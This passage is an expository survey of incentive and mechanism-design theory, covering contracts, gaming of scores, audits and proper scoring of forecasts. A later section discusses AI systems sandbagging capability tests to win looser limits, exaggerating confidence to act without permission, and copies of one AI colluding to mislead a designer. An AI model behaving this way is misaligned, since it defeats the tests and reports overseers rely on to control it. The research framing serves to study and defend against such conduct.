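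*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) showed that this can be bad advice when the agent has another task. For example, a teacher divides time between basic skills, which a test measures perfectly, and class discussion, which nothing measures. An hour of either is worth $30 to the school. Spending *a* hours on basic skills and *b* hours on discussion costs the teacher 5*a*² + 5*b*² + 5*ab* − 60(*a* + *b*) dollars. The last term represents the satisfaction of teaching, and the term 5*ab* makes each task more tiring the more time the other one takes.

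Without a bonus, the teacher spends four hours on each task. The one-task formula recommends a bonus of $30 per hour of basic skills, which leads the teacher to spend eight hours on basic skills and two on the other task. The teacher works longer, but the value of the teaching minus the teacher's cost is $480, the same as without a bonus. The best bonus is $15 per hour, which leads to six hours on basic skills and three on the other task and raises this difference to $495.

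Holmström and Milgrom's general formula for the bonus on the measured task is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each task makes the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much time the unmeasured task loses for each extra hour spent on the measured one. In the example it is one half, so the bonus is 30 − 15 = $15. If an hour of discussion were worth $60, the best bonus would be zero, even though the test is perfect. If the two tasks made each other easier, C₁₂ would be negative, and the best bonus would be higher than in the one-task theory.

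The case for weak incentives is clearest when time spent on one task must be taken from another. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house, where the customer can measure punctuality but not care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all of the builder's attention to it. If work done without care is worthless, the customer does best to pay a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. A builder on a fixed fee has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the customer asks.

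This result assumes that people do some work willingly, since an agent who works only for a bonus will do nothing for a fixed wage. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest that employers with more than one worker put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The employer can then offer strong performance pay in the first job without drawing effort away from the second.

The second task can also be pure manipulation. Suppose the measure is x = e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is real work, worth a dollar per unit, and e₂ is faking. If each costs the agent half its square in dollars, an agent paid a dollar per unit of x produces one unit of each. The work is worth a dollar, but the agent's total cost is also a dollar, so there is no net gain. The best rate is 50 cents per unit, which yields half the net gain that would be possible if the agent couldn't fake. Holmström interprets the Wells Fargo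 scandal this way. Managers at the bank, under pressure to meet sales goals, opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

### Thresholds and the case for linear pay

Many employers pay a bonus for reaching a target, and sales quotas and exam cut-offs work the same way. Suppose a salesperson earns $1,000 for making 100 sales in a month. With two days left, someone with 60 sales can't reach the target and someone with 105 has already passed it, so both have a reason to delay any remaining deals and get a head start on the next month. Someone with 97 sales has a reason to offer whatever discount will bring three deals forward.

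Thresholds also encourage gambling. A salesperson who is sure of 90 sales earns no bonus. A riskier plan with equal chances of 100 sales or 40 lowers average sales to 70 but raises the expected bonus to $500. Under a commission of $10 per sale, the safe plan would earn $900 and the gamble $700 on average. A commission also pays the same for a sale today as for a sale next month.

The basic theory can recommend thresholds. James Mirrlees found that if the noise follows a normal distribution and punishments can be unlimited, the designer can get as close as it likes to the ideal outcome by paying a fixed wage and imposing an extreme punishment if the measured result falls below a very low threshold. A result that low is overwhelming evidence of shirking, so a diligent agent is almost never punished. But the model assumes that the agent chooses its effort once, without seeing interim results.

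Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, dropped this assumption. In one version of their model, the agent makes one sale or none in each period and can adjust effort after seeing all the results so far. The agent's attitude to risk doesn't change with wealth, and effort has a financial cost. Past sales therefore don't affect how the agent weighs the next one, and the designer faces the same problem in every period. The best contract offers the same base pay and the same bonus per sale each time, so total pay is a linear function of total sales. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the result partly to the agent's many options, which the agent could use to exploit a more complicated rule. They consider the model best suited to periods of up to about a year in which profits come from steady effort.

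*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) gives a different argument for linear pay. The designer knows only some of the agent's possible actions, and judges each contract by the worst result that an unknown action could cause. Suppose the agent receives one third of output, and the designer knows of an action that produces $1,500 on average and costs the agent $100. That action would leave the agent with $400 on average, so the agent will choose a different one only if it leaves at least $400 after costs. The agent's pay must therefore average at least $400. The designer receives twice what the agent does, and so is sure of at least $800 on average.

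A threshold can give a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the known action produces $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability, and the designer pays $1,000 whenever output reaches $1,500. The known action again leaves the agent with $400 on average. But the agent may also have a costless action that produces exactly $1,500 slightly more than 40 percent of the time and otherwise nothing. The agent would prefer that action, which would leave the designer with about $200 on average.

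Carroll proved that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. All the designer knows is a minimum for the agent's expected payoff. To turn this into a minimum for itself, it needs an inequality that holds at every output y:

y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y),

where w(y) is the agent's pay and κ and λ are constants, with λ positive. Carroll shows that, apart from trivial cases, the guarantee of any useful contract comes from an inequality like this. Now raise the pay at each output until the two sides are equal, which makes w a straight line. The agent earns at least as much as before at every output, so the agent's minimum doesn't fall, and neither does the designer's. If the line includes a fixed payment, the designer can drop it without changing what the agent does.

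When the designer knows of only one action, with average output y and cost c, the best share to give the agent is √(c/y). In the example, this is 26 percent, which guarantees the designer $825.

The proof assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, that pay can't be negative, and that the designer doesn't choose the contract at random. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found that drawing the agent's share at random before offering the contract can improve the guarantee by an arbitrarily large factor, although each contract in the draw should still be linear. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) extends a related worst-case argument to agents with several tasks.

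Carroll's guarantee covers unknown ways of producing output, but not unknown ways of faking it. It protects the designer only because the designer keeps two thirds of the actual output, and a share of faked sales is worth nothing.

### Scores built from features that agents can inflate

Designers also use measures to sort people or things, as when a lender judges who will repay or a search engine judges which sites are useful. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies how much weight such a designer should give to data that people can inflate.

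Each agent has a natural value η, which the designer wants to estimate, and a gaming ability γ. The designer commits to a score of βx plus a constant, where x is the data it observes. The agent responds by presenting

x = η + mβγ,

where m describes how easy the data are to manipulate. Agents therefore inflate x more when the score gives it more weight. If they all had the same gaming ability, the designer could simply subtract the inflation. The difficulty is that a high x may come from a good applicant or from a skilled manipulator.

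Suppose that η and γ are unrelated, both have a variance of 1, and m is 1. With the best constant, the average squared error of the score is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences, and the second is the error from inflation. A designer who estimates the weight from data collected before anyone had a reason to game will choose β = 1. Once agents respond, the error is 1, no better than giving everyone the same score.

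The designer might then collect new data and estimate the weight again. If agents respond to a weight of β, regressing η on x gives a new weight of 1/(1 + β²). Repeating this process leads to a weight of 0.68, where the regression gives the same weight again and the error is 0.318. But minimizing the error formula directly gives 2β³ + β = 1, so the best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.289.

Reducing the weight slightly from 0.68 does little harm to the prediction, because 0.68 is the best weight for the data that agents produce under it and the error is flat near its minimum. Even a slight reduction also improves the data, because agents inflate less. Frankel and Kartik proved that the best committed weight is below every positive weight that regression would confirm, whether or not gaming ability is related to the natural value.

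The designer has to keep the weight at 0.59 even though a regression on the new data would give 0.74, because switching to 0.74 would bring the gaming back. Competition makes this restraint harder, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose out to banks that don't. The conclusion can reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself, as a college might if students who are good at preparing for tests also do well in their courses.

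Ian Ball extended this model in 2020 to several features, with the agent having a separate natural value and gaming ability for each. According to Frankel and Kartik, Ball found that under certain conditions the best rule one can commit to in advance gives every feature less weight than the rule that regression would confirm.

Adding a second feature to the example shows how the weights should differ. Suppose both features reflect η, but for the same reward agents inflate the first eight times as much as the second, and skill at inflating one is unrelated to skill at inflating the other. The error is then (1 − β₁ − β₂)² + 64β₁⁴ + β₂⁴, and the best weights are about 0.14 and 0.54. The weight on the easily inflated feature is still a quarter of the other, because agents inflate a feature in proportion to its weight and so have little reason to inflate one with a small weight. In a Kenyan field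 trial with phone data, researchers tested weights chosen to allow for gaming.

### Falsification and audits

In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) study agents who can falsify their scores, such as families who give false addresses to get into good schools and doctors who escalate treatment to move their patients up organ waiting lists. In their model, each agent has a natural score and can present a different one at a cost. They allow the designer to use nonlinear rules and find that the best rule may require agents to submit falsified scores.

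For example, suppose a college wants to admit everyone whose natural score is at least 50. Admission is worth $2,000 to each applicant, and each added point costs $100 to fake. If the cut-off is 50, applicants with natural scores from 30 to 49 will fake their way in. If the college raises the cut-off to 70, applicants with natural scores from 50 to 69 will fake their way to 70, and no one below 50 will find faking worthwhile. The college then admits the right people, but some of them spend up to $2,000 on faking points.

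The college could avoid the forgery by admitting people at random, with a probability that rises steadily from zero at a score of 40 to one at 60. Each added point then raises the chance of admission by 5 percentage points, which is worth $100 to the applicant, the same as the cost of faking the point. Nobody gains by falsifying, but the college admits some applicants below 50 and rejects some above it. When forgery is cheap, a designer therefore has to accept some mistakes or make honest people pay to stand out.

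Audits offer another way to make lying expensive. If a lie gains the agent g, the designer audits a share p of reports, and an audited liar pays a penalty F that includes repaying the gain, honesty is better for a risk-neutral agent when

pF > g.

If an agent gains $100 by lying and pays a $1,000 penalty when caught, the designer must audit more than one report in ten to deter lying. If auditors detect only half of the lies they examine, the designer must audit more than one in five. The penalty should also grow with the size of the lie. If agents gain 10 cents for each dollar by which they overstate their output, and the designer audits 5 percent of reports, a penalty of more than $2 per dollar overstated deters lies of every size.

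As with random checks on peer reviews, higher stakes allow fewer audits, but agents can't pay more than they have. If the designer can collect at most $150, it must audit more than two thirds of reports to deter a $100 lie. Auditors also make mistakes, so heavy penalties will drive away cautious people who fear failing an audit despite being honest. The designer has to keep auditing even when everyone is honest and the audits find nothing. The formula also depends on auditors being honest, which is unsafe to assume when the audited firms choose and pay them, as in a field experiment in Gujarat.

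### Evidence that agents can hide but not forge

Some claims are impossible to fake. A job applicant can hide a diploma but can't produce one they don't have. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont analysed such cases in 1986, in a model where each type of agent can pose as some other types but not all.

The revelation principle can fail when people can tell some lies but not others. Suppose Ann can pose as Ben, and Ben can pose as Cal, but Ann can't pose as Cal. The designer wants to reward Ben and Cal but not Ann. If it rewards everyone who claims to be Ben, Ann will make that claim. If it rewards only those who claim to be Cal, Ben can lie and get the reward, but Ann can't. No mechanism in which everyone is honest achieves this. The principle holds if, whenever one person can pose as a second and the second can pose as a third, the first can also pose as the third. Hiding evidence meets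 this condition, because an applicant with three diplomas who can pass for someone with two can also pass for someone with one.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems. A capable system can deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but a weak system can't pass a test beyond its ability. The designer doesn't know a system's abilities or preferences. Because an AI agent acts as well as reports, the designer must also deter combinations of lying and disobedience. For example, a system might claim to be weak and then do something that the designer would permit only a weak system to do.

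AI companies already base decisions on such tests. Bergemann and colleagues quote policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that require stronger safeguards before the release of more capable models. If a lower score brings more freedom, a capable system has a reason to underperform. The theoretical model doesn't assume that the system understands this, since training that removes only detected misconduct could produce the same behaviour.

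Their sandbagging example can be restated with an AI agent that buys supplies. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million. The agent knows the right amount but prefers to spend b more, and it is able to spend at most c. The designer sets a spending limit after testing how much the agent is able to spend. The designer's loss is the square of the spending error. If the designer knew both b and c, the best limit would be $1 million − b, or c if that is lower. When this limit restrains the agent, overspending and underspending cancel out on average.

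Suppose first that more capable systems are less biased. A system that can spend $800,000 has a bias of $180,000, and one that can spend $1 million has a bias of $100,000. The best limits are $800,000 for the weaker system and $900,000 for the stronger one. Underperforming would only lower the stronger system's limit, and the weaker system can't pass the test for the higher limit. Testing therefore gives the designer the same result as if it had known everything from the start.

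Suppose that more capable systems are more biased, with a bias of $220,000 for the weaker system and $300,000 for the stronger one. The designer would like to limit the weaker system to $780,000 and the stronger one to $700,000, but the stronger system would then underperform to get the higher limit. To prevent this, the limit must never fall as the test score rises. Bergemann and colleagues proved that when bias always rises with capability, the designer can do no better than set the same limit for every system, so eliciting capability doesn't help. If bias follows the same pattern at other capabilities, and capabilities are spread evenly up to $1 million, the best common limit is about $750,000.

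If bias is highest at intermediate capabilities, testing partly helps. The designer sets one limit for a range of systems and a looser limit for the most capable systems, which can prove that they belong in that group.

The model assumes that the designer knows how bias varies with capability, which is much harder to learn than a system's score. It also takes the tests as given. Bergemann and colleagues note that some researchers try to uncover hidden capabilities by adding a small amount of noise to an AI model. A test that a capable system can't deliberately fail would remove the reason for a common limit.

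The designer has more power when it can reward several AI agents for what they report about one another. It can score these reports with a proper scoring rule, and rewards for an AI system need not cost money or have an upper limit. Bergemann and colleagues show that if different types of agent have different beliefs about the others, the designer can then achieve any outcome. But they prove only that this outcome is one equilibrium. The agents might collude to reach another, and the authors leave designing rules to prevent this for future work.

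## Theorems on forecasts that influence decisions and events

A proper score makes honesty the best choice for a forecaster who cares only about the score. But people usually ask for forecasts so they can act on them, and the forecaster often cares which action they take. A manager who estimates a project's chance of success probably also wants to run the project. Training may reward an AI agent both for stating its confidence accurately and for getting permission to act.

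Suppose a company approves a project when its manager reports at least a 0.7 chance of success, and also pays the manager by the quadratic rule, with a maximum of one dollar. A manager who believes the chance is 0.65 can report 0.65 and lose the project, or report 0.7 and get it. Reporting 0.7 lowers the expected score by (0.70 − 0.65)² = 0.0025, a quarter of a cent, so the manager gains by lying if approval is worth more than that to them.

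Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, give the general condition for lying to be profitable: the value of approval must exceed the squared gap between the bar and the belief. If approval is worth 4 cents, anyone whose belief is less than 0.2 below the bar will exaggerate, so with a bar of 0.7, all those with a belief above 0.5 are approved. Comparing reports with results reveals this exaggeration only slowly. By their formula, about 2,400 projects are enough to distinguish a success rate of 65 percent from a reported 70 percent, with a 5 percent risk of error in either direction.

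Their trilemma concerns AI agents that may act without a human's permission only if they state at least a minimum level of confidence. When an agent's confidence in the most useful action is below that minimum, it must either report its confidence truthfully and wait for permission, exaggerate its confidence and act alone, or choose a safer but less useful action, if there is one.

### Bars that allow for exaggeration

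The company wouldn't restore honesty by softening the bar so that the chance of approval rises gradually with the report. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, proved that when the payment for accuracy is fixed, the only approval rules that keep everyone honest are those that ignore the report.

The quadratic rule shows why. Under this rule, reporting r instead of an honest p costs (r − p)² dollars, so if honesty is best for everyone, the lie can't raise the value of approval by more than that. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into a thousand equal steps, each step can change the value of approval by at most a millionth of a dollar, and the total change is at most a thousandth. With a million steps, the limit on the total is a millionth, and it approaches zero as the steps get smaller. The chance of approval must therefore be the same for every report.

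Some distortions are easy to undo. If approval is worth 10 cents and the chance of approval equals the report, every manager adds five percentage points, except those whose belief is close to 100 percent, and the company can subtract them. But this rule leads to poor decisions. A manager who believes a project has a 30 percent chance of success gets approval 35 percent of the time. If a success earns the company $3 million and a failure loses it $7 million, it should approve every project with a chance above 70 percent and none below. Lovén and Tarkoma proved that no straight-line rule achieves this. A company that picks the approval rule with the best results therefore gives its managers a reason to lie.

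The lies need not lead to bad decisions. The company can set the bar for approval so that a manager with a belief of 0.7 is indifferent between lying to reach it and reporting honestly. If approval is worth 4 cents, the bar is 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9. A manager with a belief of 0.72 loses 3.2 cents by reporting 0.9, so the lie is worthwhile. One with a belief of 0.68 would lose 4.8 cents and therefore reports honestly. The company approves exactly the managers whose beliefs are above 0.7, as it would if it knew their beliefs.

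The right bar doesn't depend on how many managers hold each belief, and the same method works for other strictly proper scores if the expected loss under that score replaces the squared gap. The bar can also be gradual. In the example, the company could raise the chance of approval linearly from zero at a report of 0.8 to one at 0.9. No gentler slope sorts managers perfectly, but a slightly gentler one does very little harm.

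However, a high bar works only if approval is not worth too much to the manager. Reporting 1 costs a manager with a belief of 0.7 only 9 cents, so if approval is worth more than that, no bar is high enough to prevent it. The company could pay more for accuracy, or approve only some of the managers who report 1. If approval is worth 36 cents, approving one in four of them cuts the value of reporting 1 to 9 cents. That keeps out every bad project, but it also turns away three quarters of the good ones. The logarithmic score avoids this limit only by imposing infinite penalties, which cannot be enforced.

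The company also has to know what approval is worth to its managers. If it assumes 4 cents and the true value is 1 cent, a bar of 0.9 shuts out everyone with a belief below 0.8. If the true value is 9 cents, the same bar admits everyone with a belief above 0.6. Even if 4 cents is correct, the reports will mislead anyone who takes them literally. Managers with beliefs between 0.7 and 0.9 all report exactly 0.9, so an insurer that priced the projects on those reports would charge too little.

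### Cancelling the forecaster's stake

A company that can charge the manager for approval can get both honest reports and good decisions. It pays the manager the quadratic score and deducts 4 cents whenever it approves a project. Approval then brings the manager no net gain, so the manager's payoff depends only on the score.

Craig Boutilier had worked out the general form of this remedy in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. He proved that a payment keeps an interested expert honest exactly when it equals a proper score minus the expert's stake in the decision the report leads to. The expert doesn't need to know how the designer will decide, as long as they can check afterwards what the decision was.

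An expert with a large stake may refuse these terms because the deduction can exceed the score. To ensure that the expert never does better by staying silent, the designer must guarantee them at least what they would expect from their favourite decision. When the designer and the expert want opposite things, this guarantee can cost as much as the expert's entire stake. The remedy therefore costs least when the expert has little at stake or wants roughly what the designer wants.

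Designers rarely know a stake exactly. Boutilier proved that if the designer knows each stake to within a range of width δ and always deducts the midpoint, the expert cannot gain more than δ by lying. Under the quadratic rule, an uncertainty of one cent still lets the expert profit from misstating a probability by up to ten percentage points. But such lies change the decision only near a cut-off, so the designer can limit the harm by using a score whose curve G bends most sharply there.

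### Forecasts that choose between actions

A forecaster with no stake in a decision can still have a reason to influence it. Suppose a firm will run whichever of two advertising campaigns has the higher forecast chance of success. Campaign A would succeed with probability 0.5 and campaign B with probability 0.25. The firm sees only the result of the campaign it runs, so it can score only the forecast for that campaign.

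*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes these probabilities from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster gets the firm to run A and expects 75 cents. A forecaster who claims that A has only a 0.2 chance gets the firm to run B instead, and then expects 81 cents for an honest forecast of B. The forecaster expects more from B because its failure is easier to predict, even though B is worse for the firm.

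If a campaign can only succeed or fail, the firm can fix this by deducting a dollar whenever the campaign fails. Chen and Kash (2011) explain in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* that Othman and Sandholm devised a score of this kind. An honest forecaster then expects p² dollars from a campaign that succeeds with probability p, and so wants the firm to run the better one. But a forecaster can still understate B's chances without losing any money, since the firm never runs B. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score can make honesty strictly best for every action unless the firm's choice is partly random.

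In theory, the firm can solve the problem by choosing at random. Chen and Kash worked out which scores are proper for any way of choosing, including random ones. In the simplest version, the firm gives every campaign some chance of running, and divides the usual score for the campaign it runs by the probability of choosing that campaign. If the firm runs A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, it multiplies B's score by 100 but awards it only one time in a hundred. On average, the forecaster receives the full score for both forecasts whatever the probabilities of running A and B, and so can't gain by changing those probabilities.

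If a successful campaign is worth $1 million, running B one time in a hundred costs the firm $2,500 on average. The firm's payment to the forecaster can also jump from under $2 to as much as $100, which a cautious forecaster may dislike. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking a very bad action at random. For example, a hospital will not give one patient in a hundred a treatment that it expects to be fatal. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

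Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed, face the same difficulty. Traders forecast the result of each possible action, the firm acts on the final forecasts, and the market cancels trades on the actions the firm didn't take. In one common design, a trader who changes a forecast receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one.

Suppose the market gives A a 0.5 chance, which is correct, and B a 0.6 chance, when B's true chance is 0.4. The last trader knows the true chances. Lowering B to 0.4 would make the firm choose A, which would cancel the trade and earn nothing. Lowering B only to 0.51 keeps B in the lead and earns 2.8 cents on average. Chen and Kash report that Othman and Sandholm proved that such a market cannot be proper if the firm always takes the action with the highest forecast.

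### Selling shares to the forecaster

A designer may want to know more than whether an action will succeed but be unwilling to randomize. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied what such a designer can learn from an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its results, if the designer always follows the recommendation. They proved that, apart from degenerate cases, the designer can strictly reward the expert only for recommending the best action and for stating that action's expected value to the designer.

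A payment rule that leads an expert to recommend the action with the highest expected value cannot also reward an accurate forecast of the risk. Suppose two actions have the same expected value, but one is safe and the other is risky. If an honest forecast of the safe action paid more, the expert would recommend the safe action even when it was slightly worse. To prevent that, both forecasts must pay the same, so the payment can depend only on expected value.

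Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that every payment rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a project will earn between nothing and $100,000, and each share pays one dollar per thousand dollars earned. The designer sells the first share for $1, the second for $2, and so on up to $100. An expert who thinks the best plan will earn $60,000 on average buys about 60 shares and expects a profit of $1,770. If the expert instead recommended a plan they expected to earn $50,000, their expected profit would be at most $1,225. The expert therefore does best by recommending the best plan, and the designer can infer how much they expect it to earn from the number of shares they buy.

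Othman and Sandholm's score fits this description. Reporting a success probability of q is equivalent to buying 2q shares for a total of q² dollars, where each share pays a dollar on success. When there are several experts, the designer must not let them sell shares short, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad plan.

All of this requires the designer to say beforehand how much each possible result is worth. A company that cares only about earnings can do this, but a government choosing a health policy would find it much harder.

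### Forecasts that change the event

Publishing a forecast can affect the event even when nobody uses the forecast to choose among actions. Suppose donors give more readily to a charity when it looks likely to reach its fundraising target. If a well-known forecaster announces a probability of q, the true probability becomes f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. The only forecast that is still accurate after its announcement is 0.5.

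A proper score doesn't reward that forecast most. Under the quadratic rule, announcing 0.5 earns 75 cents on average. Announcing 1 raises the true probability to 0.8 and earns 80 cents, and so does announcing 0, which lowers it to 0.2. The forecaster gives up some accuracy to make the event easier to predict. Hudson cites a 2023 paper by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues as finding that the forecast with the best expected score is usually one that the forecaster would no longer believe after announcing it.

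Calculus puts a limit on the error. For a score built from a smooth curve G, the expected payment is G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q). Setting its slope to zero gives the error of the best report:

q − f(q) = f′(q)G′(q)/G″(q).

If the best report is 0 or 1, the absolute value of the right side is an upper limit on the error. Under the quadratic rule, G′/G″ is q − ½, so the error is at most half of f′, the rate at which the event's probability changes with the forecast. In the charity example, the limit is 30 percentage points and the actual error is 20.

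For a yes-or-no event, the designer can shrink this error by choosing a curve with a small G′/G″. With G(q) = e¹⁰ᑫ, the ratio is one tenth, and the forecaster announces 0.65, which makes the true probability 0.59. But G″ is about 22,000 times larger at 1 than at 0, so on a fixed budget this curve offers almost no reward for accuracy about unlikely events.

Even an accurate forecast can do harm when several different forecasts would each be accurate if announced. Suppose that announcing a 50 percent chance of a bank run makes the chance 50 percent, while announcing 98 percent frightens depositors enough to make it 98. Both forecasts are accurate, but the quadratic rule pays 75 cents for the first and 98 cents for the second. Hudson worries that a powerful AI system trained to predict well would push the world towards the most predictable outcomes.

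### Scoring forecasters against each other

If a forecast affects events only through the designer's response, the designer can ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. None of these forecasts changes the event it describes. The problem is then again one of choosing between actions, and a single forecaster can steer the choice. Hudson solves this by asking two or more forecasters and paying each one their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero.

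Suppose Ann and Ben both know that campaigns A and B have true chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25. The firm believes the more optimistic forecast for each campaign and runs the campaign that looks better. If both are honest, the firm runs A and each earns zero. If Ann claims that A has a 0.2 chance, the firm uses Ben's 0.5 and still runs A, and she loses 9 cents to Ben. If she claims that B has a 0.6 chance, the firm runs B, and she loses 12 cents.

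If both claim that A has a 0.2 chance, the firm runs B and they earn zero again. But then either could gain 9 cents by telling the truth about A, so this is not an equilibrium. Steering the firm towards a predictable campaign no longer helps, because it raises both scores equally.

Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the firm takes the action it prefers and all forecasters are honest about that action. The firm doesn't have to value each outcome beforehand. Hudson also proved that any rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum if it treats all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the actions not taken, but they also have no strict incentive to be honest about them. The firm can create that incentive by choosing its action at random, and unlike in Chen and Kash's scheme, it can randomize only among actions it would be willing to take.

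Hudson trained neural networks on this objective in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Their predictions became more accurate for all the actions, and the simulated decision-maker's results kept improving. Networks trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and its results levelled off.

The theorem assumes that the forecasters all know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a forecaster can again gain by misreporting. Suppose Ann knows that B's chance is 0.45, while Ben believes it is 0.25, and both know that A's is 0.5. If Ann is honest, the firm runs A and she earns nothing. If she claims 0.51 for B, the firm runs B, and she expects to win 3.6 cents because Ben's forecast is much worse than hers. She therefore has a reason to steer the firm towards whatever she knows more about than Ben does. Hudson leaves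 the case of unequal information to future work.

The forecasters must also not collude. When Ann and Ben both understate A's chances, they earn zero, the same as when they are honest. If both would rather see B run, even for a trivial reason, they lose nothing by agreeing to lie. The firm's only protection is the 9 cents that either could gain by breaking the agreement. This protection is weak if the forecasters can punish each other later, or if they are copies of one AI system with a shared goal.

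### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

So far the designer has chosen which outcomes the forecast covers. The designer can omit outcomes that matter, and covering every outcome may make the forecast too long to read. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) studies how to get the forecasters to choose the outcomes instead.

In their example, a company can keep its old software or install a new version. It values exceeding its performance target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. The chances of these outcomes, in that order, are 5, 65, 25 and 5 percent for the old software and 45, 30, 5 and 20 percent for the new version. The old software is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.60 against 7.45.

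If a forecaster combines the two good outcomes and the company treats them as equally likely, the old software still appears better. If the forecaster also combines the two kinds of failure, the new version appears better, at 7.75 against 7.40, because the company can no longer see that most of the new version's failures would be major.

No score can make a single forecaster choose the right amount of detail for every possible decision. Sometimes the company needs only the simplest list, which combines all outcomes into one, so that list must receive the highest score. But then the forecaster can always submit it, and the company cannot tell what is missing.

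If the company has two forecasters, Ann proposes a list of outcomes and Ben may split them further. Let s₁ and s₂ measure the simplicity of Ann's and Ben's lists, from 0 to 1. Ann receives 2s₁ − s₂ and Ben receives the negative of that. If Ben's extra detail changes the company's decision, Ann also pays him 4, which is more than she could gain from simplicity. If she combines the two kinds of failure, Ben will separate them and receive the 4. Hudson and colleagues proved that in equilibrium Ann proposes the simplest list for which no further detail would change the decision, and Ben repeats it.

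A company that only wants the right decision needs less detail. In a second version of the mechanism, Ann may respond to Ben by splitting his list again, and she avoids the penalty if this restores the original decision. Suppose the company keeps the old software whenever the two options look equal. Ann can then combine all four outcomes into one. If Ben separates success from failure to make the new version look better, she separates minor from major failures, which changes the decision back to the old software.

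Both versions assume that Ann and Ben know the full forecast. They also assume that the company can work out what it would decide given any list it receives, and that extra detail never confuses the company.

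## Theorems on calibration tests and forecasting contests

Besides scoring each forecast, an evaluator can check whether a forecaster is *calibrated*. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Calibration makes forecasts easy to use, because a traveller who wants an umbrella whenever rain is more than 70 percent likely can apply the same rule in every city with a calibrated forecaster. But a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the weather.

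### Calibration without knowledge

In a 1998 paper, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many editors rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to be published.

The forecaster has to randomize. If the forecasts were predictable, an adversary who controlled the weather could make them miscalibrated by having it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50 percent.

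Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against such a rainmaker. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could announce each day's true chance of rain, rounded to one of a fixed set of numbers, and would be calibrated. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if a player in a finite game can keep the expected loss below some level whenever the opponent's strategy is known in advance, then a single randomized strategy keeps it below that level against every opponent strategy. So the forecaster doesn't need to know the rainmaker's strategy. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N, or 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points.

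The minimax theorem doesn't provide the strategy, but *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple one. Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 10 percent and keeps a record of past errors. So far, it has rained on six more of the 40 percent days than it should have, and on three too few of the 50 percent days. The forecaster now says 40 percent with probability 1/3 and 50 percent with probability 2/3. If it rains, a 40 percent forecast increases the excess, while a 50 percent forecast reduces the shortfall. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With these probabilities, the effects almost cancel on average whatever the weather, and a finer grid of forecasts makes them cancel more closely.

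If some forecast has no error so far, the forecaster uses that one. Otherwise, such a pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists, because it can't rain less often than a forecast of 0 or more often than a forecast of 100 percent, so the errors must change sign somewhere in between. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it only repairs the past record.

Foster and Hart suggest that the ease of calibration may help explain why good calibration is so common. When the website FiveThirtyEight checked 107,962 forecasts of about 10 percent, the events had happened 9 percent of the time. Foster and Hart don't claim that anyone used their method, but if calibration is this easy, a good record of it is weak evidence of skill.

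### Better tests and their limits

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that no test can screen out ignorant forecasters if it must reach a verdict in a finite time and must pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. If such a test passes every true expert with probability 95 percent, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with probability 95 percent on every possible sequence of events. The minimax argument applies again, because a forecaster who knew nature's strategy could pass by reporting it.

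Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, describes a test that looks demanding but that an ignorant forecaster can almost always pass. The tester has a benchmark forecast, and the expert passes if the events that occur were more likely under the expert's forecast than under the benchmark. With ten yes-or-no events there are 1,024 possible sequences. An ignorant forecaster can pick one at random, give it probability zero, and give every other sequence a higher probability than the benchmark does. This forecast passes unless the chosen sequence occurs, so it passes with probability 1,023/1,024.

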